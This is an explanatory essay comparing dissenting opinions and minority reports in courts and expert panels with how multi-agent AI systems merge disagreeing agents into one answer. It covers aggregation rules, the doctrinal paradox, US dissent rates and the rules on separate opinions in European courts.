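# Dissenting opinions and minority reports in courts and expert panels as templates for AI outputs

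## How panels and groups of AI agents turn disagreement into one answer

A dissenting opinion is a written statement by a judge who disagrees with their own court's decision. The counterpart on an expert panel is the minority report, in which members who disagree with the majority set out their own conclusion and the evidence for it. Courts and panels need these documents because they have to issue a result even when their members still disagree. Groups of AI agents now face the same problem. AI companies sell systems in which several language models work on a user's question together, and the user usually receives one answer, with no sign of whether the models disagreed. Judges, scientists and regulators have tried many ways of recording disagreement. All have drawbacks, but some might also work for AI systems.

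### Courts and expert panels

Appeal courts normally seat an odd number of judges to avoid ties, and the judges vote on which side wins. The majority opinion gives the ruling and the reasons that more than half of them support. In courts that allow it, a judge who disagrees with the ruling can write a dissent, usually with reasons. A dissent is not binding, but lawyers in later cases sometimes cite one when they ask a court to narrow or overturn the ruling.

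A judge who writes a concurrence agrees with the majority about who should win but relies on different or additional reasons, which can outlast the majority's. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California voted with the majority but argued for strict liability, the rule that a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. The same court adopted that rule nineteen years later. Sometimes most of the judges agree on the winner but no single set of reasons has the support of more than half of them, so the case has no majority opinion.

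A regulator or minister puts a question to an expert panel, then decides whether to act on the answer. Some panels ask all their members to accept a single consensus text, with no separate opinions. Others let the losing side attach a minority report.

This difference affects what is lost when a minority view is left out. Once the judges have voted, a dissent cannot change the result for the two parties, and its readers are later courts, lawyers and legislators. An official who has just received advice has not yet decided, so a minority view can still change the outcome if the official sees it. An AI system that answers a question is mostly in the adviser's position. For example, a user who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable still has to decide whether to sign.

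How a group should handle disagreement also depends on whether its members differ in their preferences or their judgments, a distinction the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager draw in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong and neither has a reason to reconsider. But if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is mistaken, and both have a reason to reconsider. Similarly, if one person multiplies 121 by 11 and gets 1,321 while another gets 1,331, both should check their arithmetic. A show of hands is therefore enough for a group choosing a restaurant, but when a group judges whether a drug is safe, a member's contrary answer is evidence about the drug, and readers who never hear of it are missing some of the evidence.

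### How several AI agents produce one answer

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task, often with tools such as web search. A multi-agent AI system consists of several language models, or several copies of one, that work on the same question and exchange messages. Researchers call the most common form multi-agent debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of it from 2023 to 2025 and found that in most designs, every agent can read every other agent's messages word for word and remembers nothing from earlier debates.

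In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had groups of AI agents reach one answer by either consensus or voting. Three copies of one model take on personas that the system generates to suit the task, such as a medical expert, a scientist and a student. They speak in turn, respond to one another and revise their answers for up to five turns. Under a consensus rule, each agent also states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends when more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents agree, depending on the rule. Under a voting rule, the agents talk for three turns and then vote, and a tie leads to another round. This last step, turning several answers into one, is called aggregation.

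A minority answer can be lost at every step of this process, even before the agents exchange messages. Motger and colleagues found that most debates use copies of the same underlying model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. These correlated errors make the agents' agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right 78.4% of the time. If they always err together, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and a unanimous vote is no more reliable than one agent's answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) models the cases in between with a hidden "bias" variable. When it switches on, many agents become more likely to give the same wrong answer, which then outvotes the few agents that got it right. Turn-taking adds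 to the problem because, in the basic design of Kaesberg and colleagues, the second agent can respond to the first before working out its own answer. When the researchers made all agents draft independently first, performance improved by up to 3.3%.

Agents then exchange messages and readily change their answers after reading the others'. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) found that one round of debate among seven AI judges raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, with almost no change in accuracy.

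Views can also be lost because of limits on how much agents store or pass on. The agents in *Voting or Consensus?* kept messages from only the last two turns, so they soon lost any objection that nobody repeated. About a tenth of the designs surveyed by Motger and colleagues pass on summaries instead of full messages, which saves computation but risks leaving out a detail that conflicts with the rest. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that agents lose facts critical to the issue as they converge.

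Among the 97 systems in the survey with a clearly specified aggregation rule, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus. A majority vote discards the minority answer even when it is right. In the three-agent debates of *Minority Sentinel* (2026), 39.1% of questions ended in a 2 to 1 split, and the lone agent was right in a quarter of those. A consensus requirement removes the minority earlier, because the discussion cannot end while too many agents disagree or, under the strictest rule, while even one does. A few systems average numerical answers, which can produce a figure that no agent proposed. For example, estimates of 10, 10 and 40 average to 20.

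Many systems leave the last step to a synthesiser, a model that reads the agents' answers and writes the one text the user sees. In 39.1% of the surveyed designs, a single judging agent of this kind decides the final answer. It usually reads the whole debate, but in some designs it reads only another agent's summary. A synthesiser can recover a correct minority answer that a vote would have rejected. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a small model trained to reconcile and correct several attempted solutions. It scored 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where majority voting scored 45%. A synthesiser can also discard a correct answer, which Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in 5.11% of the cases they audited for *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*.

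Even when a disagreement lasts until the final text, the product may not show it to the user. According to xAI's *Multi Agent* documentation, last updated in November 2026, 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader agent writes up the discussion. The user receives only the leader's tool calls and final response. The other agents' reasoning and outputs are encrypted, and the response includes them only if the programmer requests them, which lets the system continue the conversation later.

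OpenAI's documentation for its multi-agent feature describes a process closer to delegation than to debate. A root agent assigns tasks to sub-agents, by default no more than three at a time, and combines their work. The programmer receives the sub-agents' text, but the sample code prints only the root agent's text for the user and sends the sub-agents' text to a log. In another sample, three agents review a piece of software, and the instructions tell the system to "reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings" before it returns the review. A programmer who copies that sample is therefore asking the system to remove conflicts before anyone reads the review.

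### Three judges, two issues and one verdict

Groups can divide over the reasons for an answer as well as the answer itself, and then even an honest count of votes can mislead. The standard example comes from contract law, and *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) presents it with three judges. A plaintiff claims that the defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Judge 1 accepts both points. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the document forbade, but that the document was never a valid contract.

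| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each judge reasons correctly from his or her own premises, but the court's findings are inconsistent. The court finds, each time by 2 to 1, that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable, although the law makes liability follow from the first two findings. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. With the same beliefs, the judges rule for the plaintiff if they vote on each issue and derive the verdict from the results (the premise-based procedure), and for the defendant if they vote directly on the verdict (the conclusion-based procedure).

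Someone who hears only that the court found the defendant not liable by 2 to 1 can't tell how the judges decided each issue. With two yes-or-no issues, each judge can take one of four positions, so three judges can line up in 64 ways. Twenty-seven of those produce a tally of 2 to 1 against liability, and only six of the 27 are versions of the paradox. In some of the others, both judges in the majority think the contract void. The difference would matter a lot to a defendant with a hundred other customers on the same contract. If both judges think it void, the contract is probably worthless. In the paradoxical case, two of the three judges think it valid, and the next customer to sue may well win.

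It also makes the dissenter, Judge 1, look like the odd one out, even though Judge 1 sides with the majority on each separate issue. The other two judges agree on the outcome but disagree with each other on both issues, so they share no reason for the verdict. If all three write opinions, a reader can easily see this.

One might hope for a cleverer voting rule that avoids the trouble. There is a theorem against it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* credits to Franz Dietrich and Christian List. It asks four modest-looking things of a rule:

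- It should work for any combination of consistent individual views.
- Its output should be consistent and should take a position on every issue.
- The group's position on each issue should depend only on the members' positions on that issue.
- Where all members agree, the group should agree with them.

When the issues are linked as they are in the contract case, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed member's views always become the group's. Every practical procedure therefore fails at least one condition. Voting issue by issue breaks the third, because the court's position on liability no longer depends on what the judges think about liability. Voting on the verdict alone avoids the contradiction but breaks the second, because the court takes no collective position on the contract or the breach.

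The two procedures usually give the same result. For cases where they conflict, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue in *The One and the Many* that neither is always better. They propose that the judges discuss the conflict openly and take a "metavote" on which procedure to use, weighing factors such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences are. That seems right, since otherwise the outcome would depend on which procedure the court habitually uses.

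As Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation*, what holds for the court holds equally for a political assembly or an expert committee. The table would also look the same with three AI agents in place of the judges. A system that votes on final answers would output "not liable". A synthesiser that collected the points on which most agents agreed could output "liable" from the same three answers, and the user could not know that the software's design had decided the result. Zhu and colleagues found a similar failure in medical systems, which reported one agreed diagnosis because several agents had picked the same option, although their reasons for picking it were incompatible. They found neglected contradictions of this sort in 5.48% of cases.

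### Survival, recording and uptake

In a court, panel or AI system, a minority view can fail to influence a decision because the people or agents who held it drop it during discussion, because nobody records it where the decision-maker could find it, or because the decision-maker doesn't take it into account. We can call these failures of survival, recording and uptake.

Recorded dissent does not always match what members of a group think. A judge who still disagrees after the last conference may sign the majority opinion anyway, because a dissent takes weeks to write and annoys colleagues, and the disagreement then goes unrecorded. Legal scholars call this tendency dissent aversion. Something similar may happen inside language models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that adopt the majority's answer can still carry an internal trace of the premise behind their original one, though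 this trace does not prove that they believe the premise. Some organisations also use assigned dissent, in which they tell a member or an agent to argue against the majority, so the record may contain an objection that nobody held.

A designer who knows which of the three has failed knows what to fix. If agents abandon their answers in the first round of messages, a better report format will not help, because no disagreement is left to report. The designer has to save the answers before the agents see one another's. If the answers survive in a log that the user never opens, the designer can leave the agents' discussion unchanged and fix the display.

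Uptake is the hardest of the three to judge because a reader can take the minority view into account without agreeing with it. If one agent in five suspects a rarer disease, a doctor who orders the test that would settle the question and then treats the common disease has taken that view into account. So has a doctor who checks the lone agent's reasoning and rejects it because the agent misread the scan.

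## Signed dissents in the United States federal courts

A federal judge in the United States who disagrees with a ruling can publish a signed dissent, whereas French courts and the European Union's Court of Justice issue a single judgment that discloses no disagreement. Scholars have compiled good figures on how often American federal judges dissent and how often later courts cite their dissents.

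### From first vote to published dissent

Three judges normally decide a federal appeal, and nine justices sit on the Supreme Court. After hearing the lawyers, the judges meet in private and take a first vote. A judge in the majority then drafts the court's opinion and circulates it. A judge on the losing side can join it anyway, ask for changes, or circulate a draft dissent. The majority's author often rewrites parts of the opinion to answer a draft dissent, and the dissenter may revise in response. Judges can change their votes until the court publishes the opinions. The published dissent names its author and any judge who joined it.

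*Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) cites a count from the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms, in which at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and publication in 36.6% of cases. Most of those who switched joined the majority. When Justice Byron White first voted with the minority, he moved to the majority 22.5% of the time, but he made the opposite move only 3.3% of the time. The count can't distinguish justices who were persuaded by their colleagues from those who decided that continuing to disagree wasn't worth the effort.

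A dissenting justice can also emphasise the disagreement by reading the dissent aloud. When the Supreme Court announces a decision, the justices usually summarise only the majority opinion aloud. In her lecture *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2007) explained that a justice who reads out a dissent is signalling that the majority is badly wrong about something important. She had done this only six times in thirteen terms before doing it twice in the 2006–07 term.

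### How often judges dissent

The paper by Epstein and co-authors has become the standard source on dissent rates, but some of its figures should be read carefully. Its introduction gives 62% as the share of cases with a dissent in a sample of Supreme Court opinions from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms. A later footnote corrects the sample's rate to 58.8% and gives 62% as the rate for all cases from 1952 to 2008.

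Epstein and colleagues report two dissent rates, 2.6% and 7.8%, for the federal courts of appeals, the level below the Supreme Court. For the 2.6% figure, they divided the number of dissents from 1990 to 2007 by the number of appeals that ended on the merits. That total includes some cases that ended without an opinion, for instance because the parties settled, and many unpublished decisions. Judges rarely dissent from an unpublished decision, because in most courts nobody can cite it as precedent. The 7.8% figure comes from a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, of which 80 drew a dissent. It leaves out the routine unpublished cases, so it is probably too high as an estimate for all appeals, but it is fairer to compare with the Supreme Court's rate because published cases tend to be harder. On that comparison, Supreme Court cases draw dissents roughly seven times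 as often.

Appeals judges record disagreement about reasons even less often than disagreement about the verdict, so readers will almost never find out if three judges reached the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Only 0.6% of the published appeals opinions came with a concurrence, compared with 40.3% of Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2008.

The Supreme Court's recent dissent rates are close to the older ones. Each term starts in October and is named for that year. For the 2024 term, *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tally, lists a dissent in 33 of 58 cases with full opinions, or 56.9%. In another six, nobody dissented, but at least one justice accepted the result and not all of the reasoning. For the 2025 term, which ended in October 2026, the vote counts in Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* show a dissent in 32 of 57 argued cases, or 56%. Epstein,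 Martin and Nelson (2025), in *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term*, traced the rate in argued cases back to 1953 and found a low of 39% in the 2013 term and a high of 78% in the 1959 term.

These rates leave out most of the emergency docket, where the Court rules on urgent requests, usually without oral argument and sometimes without giving reasons. Vladeck (2026), in *Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 133 such rulings by the full Court in the 2025 term, more than twice as many as its argued decisions. According to ProPublica's *A Troubling Milestone* (2026), the 2024 term was the first in which the Court decided more cases by secret ballot, with few signed opinions, than after argument in open court. A justice who votes against an emergency ruling does not have to disclose that vote, so an order with no noted dissent is weak evidence that all nine agreed.

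### Why judges who disagree stay silent

Judges must write the majority opinions assigned to them, but they can choose whether to write a dissent. Epstein and colleagues, including Posner, who was an appeals judge, explain dissent aversion (judges' reluctance to dissent) as a trade-off. A dissent takes the author's time and makes extra work for the majority, whose members may be less accommodating in a later case. In return, the dissenter gets the satisfaction of stating a view and perhaps some influence on the law.

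The costs should weigh more in the appeals courts, where a judge signs an average of 54 opinions a year, against 8 to 10 majority opinions for a Supreme Court justice. But there is a simpler possible reason for the gap in dissent rates. Nine people are more likely to disagree than three, even if they are no more willing to say so. To see how much of the gap this explains, the authors use a formula for the probability P that a case draws at least one dissent:

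P = d[1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of judges and p is the probability that any one of them favours the appellant, the party who brought the appeal. The formula applies when p is the same for every judge and they form their views independently. All of them then favour the appellant with probability pⁿ, and all favour the other side with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that they disagree. The willingness to dissent, d, is the share of disagreements that lead to a published dissent.

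Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of favouring the appellant (p = 0.8). Three judges all favour the appellant with probability 0.512 and all favour the other side with probability 0.008, so they disagree with probability 0.48. For nine judges, the probability of disagreement is 0.87. If judges publish every disagreement (d = 1), these are also the probabilities of a dissent. If they publish only a quarter of their disagreements (d = 0.25), the probabilities of a dissent fall to 0.12 for three judges and 0.22 for nine.

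In this example, moving from three judges to nine less than doubles the dissent rate, whatever the value of d, but the actual rate in the Supreme Court (58.8%) is about seven times the rate in the appeals courts (7.8%). Epstein and colleagues conclude that appeals judges are more averse to dissent. With p = 0.8 in both courts, d would have to be about 0.16 in the appeals courts and 0.68 in the Supreme Court to produce those rates. Appeals judges would then be keeping quiet about five disagreements in six, and the justices about one in three.

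The formula probably exaggerates the difference, because it applies d once per case, however many judges disagree. This doesn't matter on a panel of three, where only one judge can be in the minority, but on a court of nine up to four can be, and each decides separately whether to write a dissent. If each has a 25% chance of writing one, the chance of at least one dissent is 37%, not 22%. Court size would then explain a threefold gap in this example, still well short of sevenfold.

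A more serious problem is that p need not be the same in both courts. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to choose hard ones, while appeals courts also hear many appeals with an obvious answer. Suppose p is 0.95 in the appeals courts and 0.5 in the Supreme Court, and judges in both publish 59% of their disagreements. The formula then gives dissent rates of 8.4% and 58.8%, very close to the real ones, even though judges in both courts are equally averse to dissent. Comparing only published opinions removes many of the easy appeals, but we can't know whether it removes enough of them. So the gap between the two courts alone doesn't show that appeals judges are hiding more disagreement.

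Comparisons among the appeals courts are better evidence, because the panels are the same size. Epstein and colleagues found that a court with 10% more cases per judge had about 7% fewer dissents, as expected if busy judges skip optional writing. A court with 10% more judges had about 6.5% more dissents, which is also expected, since any two judges on a larger court sit together less often and have less reason to keep each other happy. But busier courts may have easier cases, and the Supreme Court's history doesn't fit the workload explanation well. According to Epstein, Martin and Nelson, the Court decided an average of 131 argued cases a term from 1969 to 1985 and 64 from 2005 to 2024. The lighter workload should have produced more dissents, but dissenting opinions per case fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

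Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* describes a new federal appeals judge who was surprised to find that colleagues suppressed written dissents in all but important cases, and who felt pressure to do the same. Ginsburg defended a version of this habit. She tried to follow the advice of Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought that on most questions a settled rule matters more than a correct one, and she gave an ambiguous provision of the tax code as an example. On this view, too many dissents make a court look indecisive and weaken the ones that matter. Some judges therefore stay silent because they have considered what readers need, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from silence caused by overwork.

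Dissent aversion also makes individual judges' voting records a misleading guide to their views. Epstein and colleagues imagine an appeals court with ten Republican appointees and two Democratic ones. Deciding alone, the Republican appointees would favour the conservative side in 70% of cases and the Democratic appointees in 30%. A Democratic appointee on this court sits with two Republican appointees about 82% of the time. If that judge never dissents, and votes with the Republican appointees whenever they are the majority on the panel, he or she will vote for the conservative side in 62.7% of cases and look, from the votes alone, like a moderate conservative.

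### How a threatened dissent changes a ruling

A judge who is willing to dissent can sometimes win because colleagues want to avoid the dissent. Epstein and colleagues describe how this can happen on a panel of three. Suppose one judge feels strongly that the appeal should fail, and the other two mildly prefer that it succeed. The first judge makes it clear that he or she will dissent if outvoted. One of the others doesn't care enough to put up with the extra work and ill will, and gives way, perhaps hoping for the same courtesy in a later case. The last judge would now have to dissent alone over a mild preference, so gives way too, and the court rules unanimously for a result that two of its three members initially opposed.

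Perhaps more often, the result stays the same but the opinion changes. The majority can decide the case on narrower grounds or soften its language until the third judge is willing to sign. Bernice Donald, an appeals judge, said from experience that judges don't want to lose the third vote, and that a proposed dissent can lead them to mute a position or back away from it. Her lecture is covered in NYU Law's *Judge Bernice Donald considers the merits of dissents in James Madison Lecture*. According to Ginsburg, Brandeis would withdraw a finished dissent if the majority made enough changes. He also withdrew some without getting any changes, when he thought the ruling would do little harm.

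Researchers can't easily measure how often a threat to dissent changes a decision, because a successful threat leaves no published dissent. The indirect evidence is that in politically charged cases, such as those on sex discrimination or abortion, panels with appointees of both parties tend to decide differently from panels with appointees of only one, even when the same party has the majority. Threats would explain the difference, but so would persuasion, where one judge points out something the other two had missed. Epstein and colleagues think persuasion is less likely when the disagreement is ideological, because the judges don't share premises to argue from.

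A judge who drops a dissent because the majority has fixed the problem has improved the opinion, while one who drops it out of exhaustion has had no effect. In both cases, the published result can be a single opinion with three signatures.

### What published dissents achieve

Ginsburg thought that nothing improves a majority opinion more than an impressive dissent. Her example was the majority opinion she wrote when the Supreme Court ruled that the Virginia Military Institute could not refuse to admit women. She said the published version was far better than her first draft because she had to answer a fierce dissent that Justice Antonin Scalia had circulated. In another case, a dissent she wrote for herself and one colleague won over enough other justices to become the opinion of the Court.

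The word counts in Epstein and colleagues' paper are at least consistent with this. They state in the introduction that a dissent lengthens the majority opinion in an appeals court by about 20%, but their tables show a larger effect. Majority opinions averaged 3,354 words without a dissent and 4,733 with one, or 41% more. The difference was still about 1,380 words after they adjusted for factors such as the court's caseload and whether it reversed the lower court. In argued Supreme Court cases, a single dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words when the majority opinion mentioned it, and with no clear increase when it did not. This suggests that much of the extra text is a reply to the dissent. Epstein and colleagues consider that text a burden the dissenter imposes on colleagues, while Ginsburg would consider it the benefit. We can't tell from length alone who is right, since a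 longer opinion may be more careful or merely more defensive.

Most dissents get very little use once published. Epstein and colleagues counted how often later opinions cited the majority opinion and the dissent from the same cases. The Supreme Court rows below cover the 206 sampled cases with exactly one dissenting opinion, and the appeals rows cover the 80 published appeals opinions that drew a dissent. A circuit is the region that one appeals court covers.

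| Opinions from | Cited by | Average citations, majority opinion | Average citations, dissent | Dissents with no citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Supreme Court | 7.81 | 0.24 | 175 of 206 |
| Supreme Court | Appeals courts | 144.96 | 1.54 | 108 of 206 |
| Appeals courts | Same circuit | 13.19 | 0.14 | 72 of 80 |
| Appeals courts | Other circuits | 5.34 | 0.14 | 75 of 80 |

Some of this gap is inevitable because lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's majority opinions, which gives them a reason to cite those opinions that doesn't apply to dissents. But the Supreme Court is free to reconsider its own rulings, and it had never cited 85% of these dissents.

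A dissent in an appeals court seems to attract the Supreme Court's attention while the Court can still change the result. The losing party can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court agrees to very few such requests. In the 1986 to 1993 terms, it took 1.7% of cases in which no appeals judge had dissented and 9.0% of those in which one had. The dissent may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the comparison does not adjust for other signs that a case matters, such as a conflict between appeals courts. But the justices' clerks do note any dissent in the memos they prepare on these requests.

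Defenders of dissent usually cite dissents whose views later prevailed. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by 7 to 1. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the Constitution is colour-blind and that all citizens are equal before the law. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), a unanimous Court held that the Constitution does not allow segregated public schools. Justice Ginsburg's example was *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), where the Court held that Black people whose ancestors had come to America as slaves could never be citizens, and Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, reversed that ruling.

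Judges can also use a dissent to address the legislature. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a tire factory, had waited too long to sue over unequal pay. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg invited Congress to change the law, and it did in 2009.

These cases show that a dissent can turn out to be right, but not how often that happens. People remember Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* because the country later accepted his view, and they have forgotten the many dissents that changed nothing. In a 2002 radio interview, excerpted on the quotations site WIST, Ginsburg said that "the greatest dissents do become court opinions". That is nearly true by definition, since becoming law is a large part of why people call a dissent great. She was talking about another lone Harlan dissent, from 1883, when the Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in places such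 as inns and theatres. The Court has never overruled that decision. When it upheld a similar ban in 1964, it relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce instead of Harlan's argument. The result Harlan wanted in *Plessy* did arrive, but it took 58 years, and nobody can say how much his dissent hastened it.

Citation counts also miss some of a dissent's influence. Epstein and colleagues followed the appeals dissents for about twenty years, which would be too short to catch another dissent like the one in *Plessy*. Citations by courts don't capture the Ledbetter dissent's effect on Congress or the Scalia dissent's effect on Ginsburg's draft. And if Epstein and colleagues are right about threats to dissent, published dissents are a poor sample of judges' objections, because a judge who can show that the majority has misread the facts or the precedents will often get the opinion changed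 and have nothing left to publish. Epstein and colleagues even suggest that published dissents are usually mistakes by judges whose arguments turned out to be too weak. That is too strong for cases like *Plessy*, where no draft would have persuaded the other seven justices. But a low citation rate is still compatible with Ginsburg's claim, because the objections that most improve a ruling may never appear as dissents.

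## European courts with one judgment and with separate opinions

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, so they can't lose their posts for signing a dissent. Judges on Europe's highest courts mostly serve fixed terms, and some need their own government's support to be reappointed. If nobody outside the court knows who disagreed, a government can't punish a judge for it. How well this protects judges depends on each court's rules.

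### The rules in Luxembourg, Strasbourg and Karlsruhe

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, makes the final decision on what EU law means. Under its Statute, every judge swears to keep the deliberations secret. A judgment must give reasons and name the judges who took part, but only the president and the registrar, who runs the court's administration, sign it. Most cases go to three, five or fifteen judges, and the number taking part must be odd. When fifteen judges decide a case, readers of the judgment cannot tell whether the vote was 15 to 0 or 8 to 7.

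A court can keep its deliberations secret and still let a judge who disagrees publish a dissent. The *UPC Statute*, which governs a patent court shared by a group of EU countries, has almost the same sentence on secrecy in its *Chapter IV* and provides for dissenting opinions two articles later.

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 45 of the Convention, any judge may deliver a separate opinion if the judgment is not unanimous "in whole or in part". For example, a judge who agrees with the majority that the police mistreated a prisoner, but disagrees that the trial was unfair, can write separately about the trial. The judgment binds the state even if some judges dissent.

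Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had existed for almost twenty years before its judges could publish a dissent. In 1960 its president, Gebhard Müller, told a parliamentary committee that, given "the German mentality", separate opinions would weaken the authority of judgments and their power to settle disputes. Parliament allowed them anyway in December 1970.

*Das Sondervotum beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Klatt, 2023) describes the procedure for separate opinions at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A judge may disagree with the result or only with the reasons, but must have argued the point in the deliberations. The judge must tell colleagues as early as possible that a separate opinion is planned, and submit the text within three weeks of the decision's completion. The court then publishes it under the judge's name. The early warning gives the majority a chance to improve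 its own text, as Ginsburg did after reading Scalia's draft dissent.

| Court | Judges' term | Separate opinions | What readers learn about the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 6 years, renewable | None | Nothing |
| European Court of Human Rights | 9 years, not renewable (until 2010, 6 years, renewable) | Signed | The count, and the names of judges who write separately |
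| German Federal Constitutional Court | 12 years, not renewable | Signed | The names of judges who write separately, and the count if the judges choose to give it |

German judges rarely use this right. Engel (2026), in *Piercing the Veil of the Panel*, calls a separate opinion "the rare exception". This is partly because of how the court divides its work. It has two senates of eight judges, but chambers of three decide more than 90% of the cases, and only a senate's decision can carry a separate opinion. Chambers made 7,794 of the 8,872 rulings that the court posted online from 1998 to 2024. Even if all the remaining rulings had carried a separate opinion, only about 12% of the posted rulings would have one.

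The chambers must be unanimous. A judge who disagrees can't publish a dissent but can send the case to the full senate, where five more judges will consider it. This power is stronger than a right to dissent because it can change the result. But Engel reports that chambers very rarely fail to agree, so either most of their cases are easy or judges who disagree usually give way.

*The Occurrence of Separate Opinions at the Federal Constitutional Court* reports that the potential for conflict in a German decision depends mainly on how many issues it has to address. The subject of the case seems to matter less. Each extra issue gives the judges something else to disagree about, as in the contract case with three judges.

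### The judicial trilemma

In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that an international court can fully have at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. They define all three terms narrowly. Judges are independent if they can decide without fear of punishment or hope of reward, and accountable if someone else decides whether they keep their jobs, usually through reappointment. A court is transparent if outsiders can tell how each judge voted.

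Suppose a judge in the fifth year of a renewable six-year term hears a case against the judge's own government and thinks the government broke the law. If votes are public, the ministers who decide on a second term will know how the judge voted. The judge can vote honestly and risk losing the post, or vote for the government and probably keep it. A non-renewable term removes this pressure because the ministers have no second term to offer. Secret votes also remove it because the ministers can't tell how the judge voted.

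Signed dissents can also expose judges who did not write one. If two of five judges sign a dissent, everyone knows that the other three supported the judgment, and one of them may have voted against his or her own government. A secrecy rule therefore has to bind every judge, because even one public dissent could reveal how the others voted.

On this account, the EU Court of Justice gives up transparency to keep renewable terms and independent judges, while the European Court of Human Rights (since 2010) and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court give up reappointment. The Unified Patent Court has renewable six-year terms and also allows dissents, so its judges should worry most that their opinions will affect their reappointment. AI agents do not come up for reappointment, so this reason for secrecy does not apply to them directly. But a developer who kept or retrained agents according to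 how often they agreed with the majority would recreate the same pressure.

### How well the trilemma fits the three courts

The best evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, because it ended reappointment in 2010 but continued to publish judges' votes. A judge there always sits on cases against the state that nominated him or her, and before the reform judges tended to favour that state. Governments might have been picking sympathetic judges, or judges might have been trying to win another term. The reform removed only the second possible cause. Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, found that it significantly reduced the favouritism, so at least some of it came from the hope of reappointment.

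The reform also changed what judges were willing to write. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, tested the common assumption that judges who can't be reappointed are more independent. They found that judges on non-renewable terms wrote more opinions, and that more of those opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge and fewer defended it. These judges were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their own state on how to fix it.

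The number of opinions might have risen because the same reform moved many simple cases to single judges and small committees, leaving a harder mix. But that would not obviously make judges more critical of their own states. Under renewable terms, the published opinions seem to have made judges look more favourable to their governments than they were.

The Luxembourg court fits the trilemma less well. *Shaping the Bench*, a study of every potential reappointment to the court, concludes that secret voting "fails to shield judges from ideological deselection". A government doesn't need to see votes to suspect that a judge chosen by its political opponents disagrees with it. Engel notes that the court also routinely names the reporting judge, who prepares the case for the others and drafts the judgment, so a government can see some of a judge's work.

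Secret voting may still protect judges' freedom to vote honestly even when it doesn't protect their jobs. If a government replaces a judge because of a guess about the judge's politics, the judge's secret votes don't affect that decision, so the judge gains nothing by voting dishonestly. This protection is weaker for reporting judges, since governments can read the judgments they draft. According to the study's published version, also titled *Shaping the Bench*, governments consider a judge's impact as well as ideology. Most judges eligible for reappointment are reappointed, partly because governments want someone with influence on the court.

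Engel found that at the German Constitutional Court, the party that nominated most of a panel's judges did not predict the panel's decisions. The reporting judge's party did not predict who won on the merits either, although it helped explain which requests for a preliminary ruling succeeded. We'd expect these results from independent judges, but their single twelve-year term may not be the reason. Each judge also needs a two-thirds majority in one house of parliament, so the parties have to propose people their opponents can accept.

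A non-renewable term also leaves a judge with a later career to think about. *The Occurrence of Separate Opinions at the Federal Constitutional Court* reports that judges' behaviour depends on the profession they pursue after leaving the court. A judge appointed at 48 must leave at 60, and may care what future colleagues or clients think of a dissent.

The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* summarises an essay that challenges the trilemma with examples from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to make judges independent might not stop a determined government or determined criminals from pressuring them. In Costa Rica and Argentina, courts with strong accountability still won some independence. Other critics object that Dunoff and Pollack rely too much on ideas about American courts and on interviews with judges, who may have their own reasons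 for defending how their courts work.

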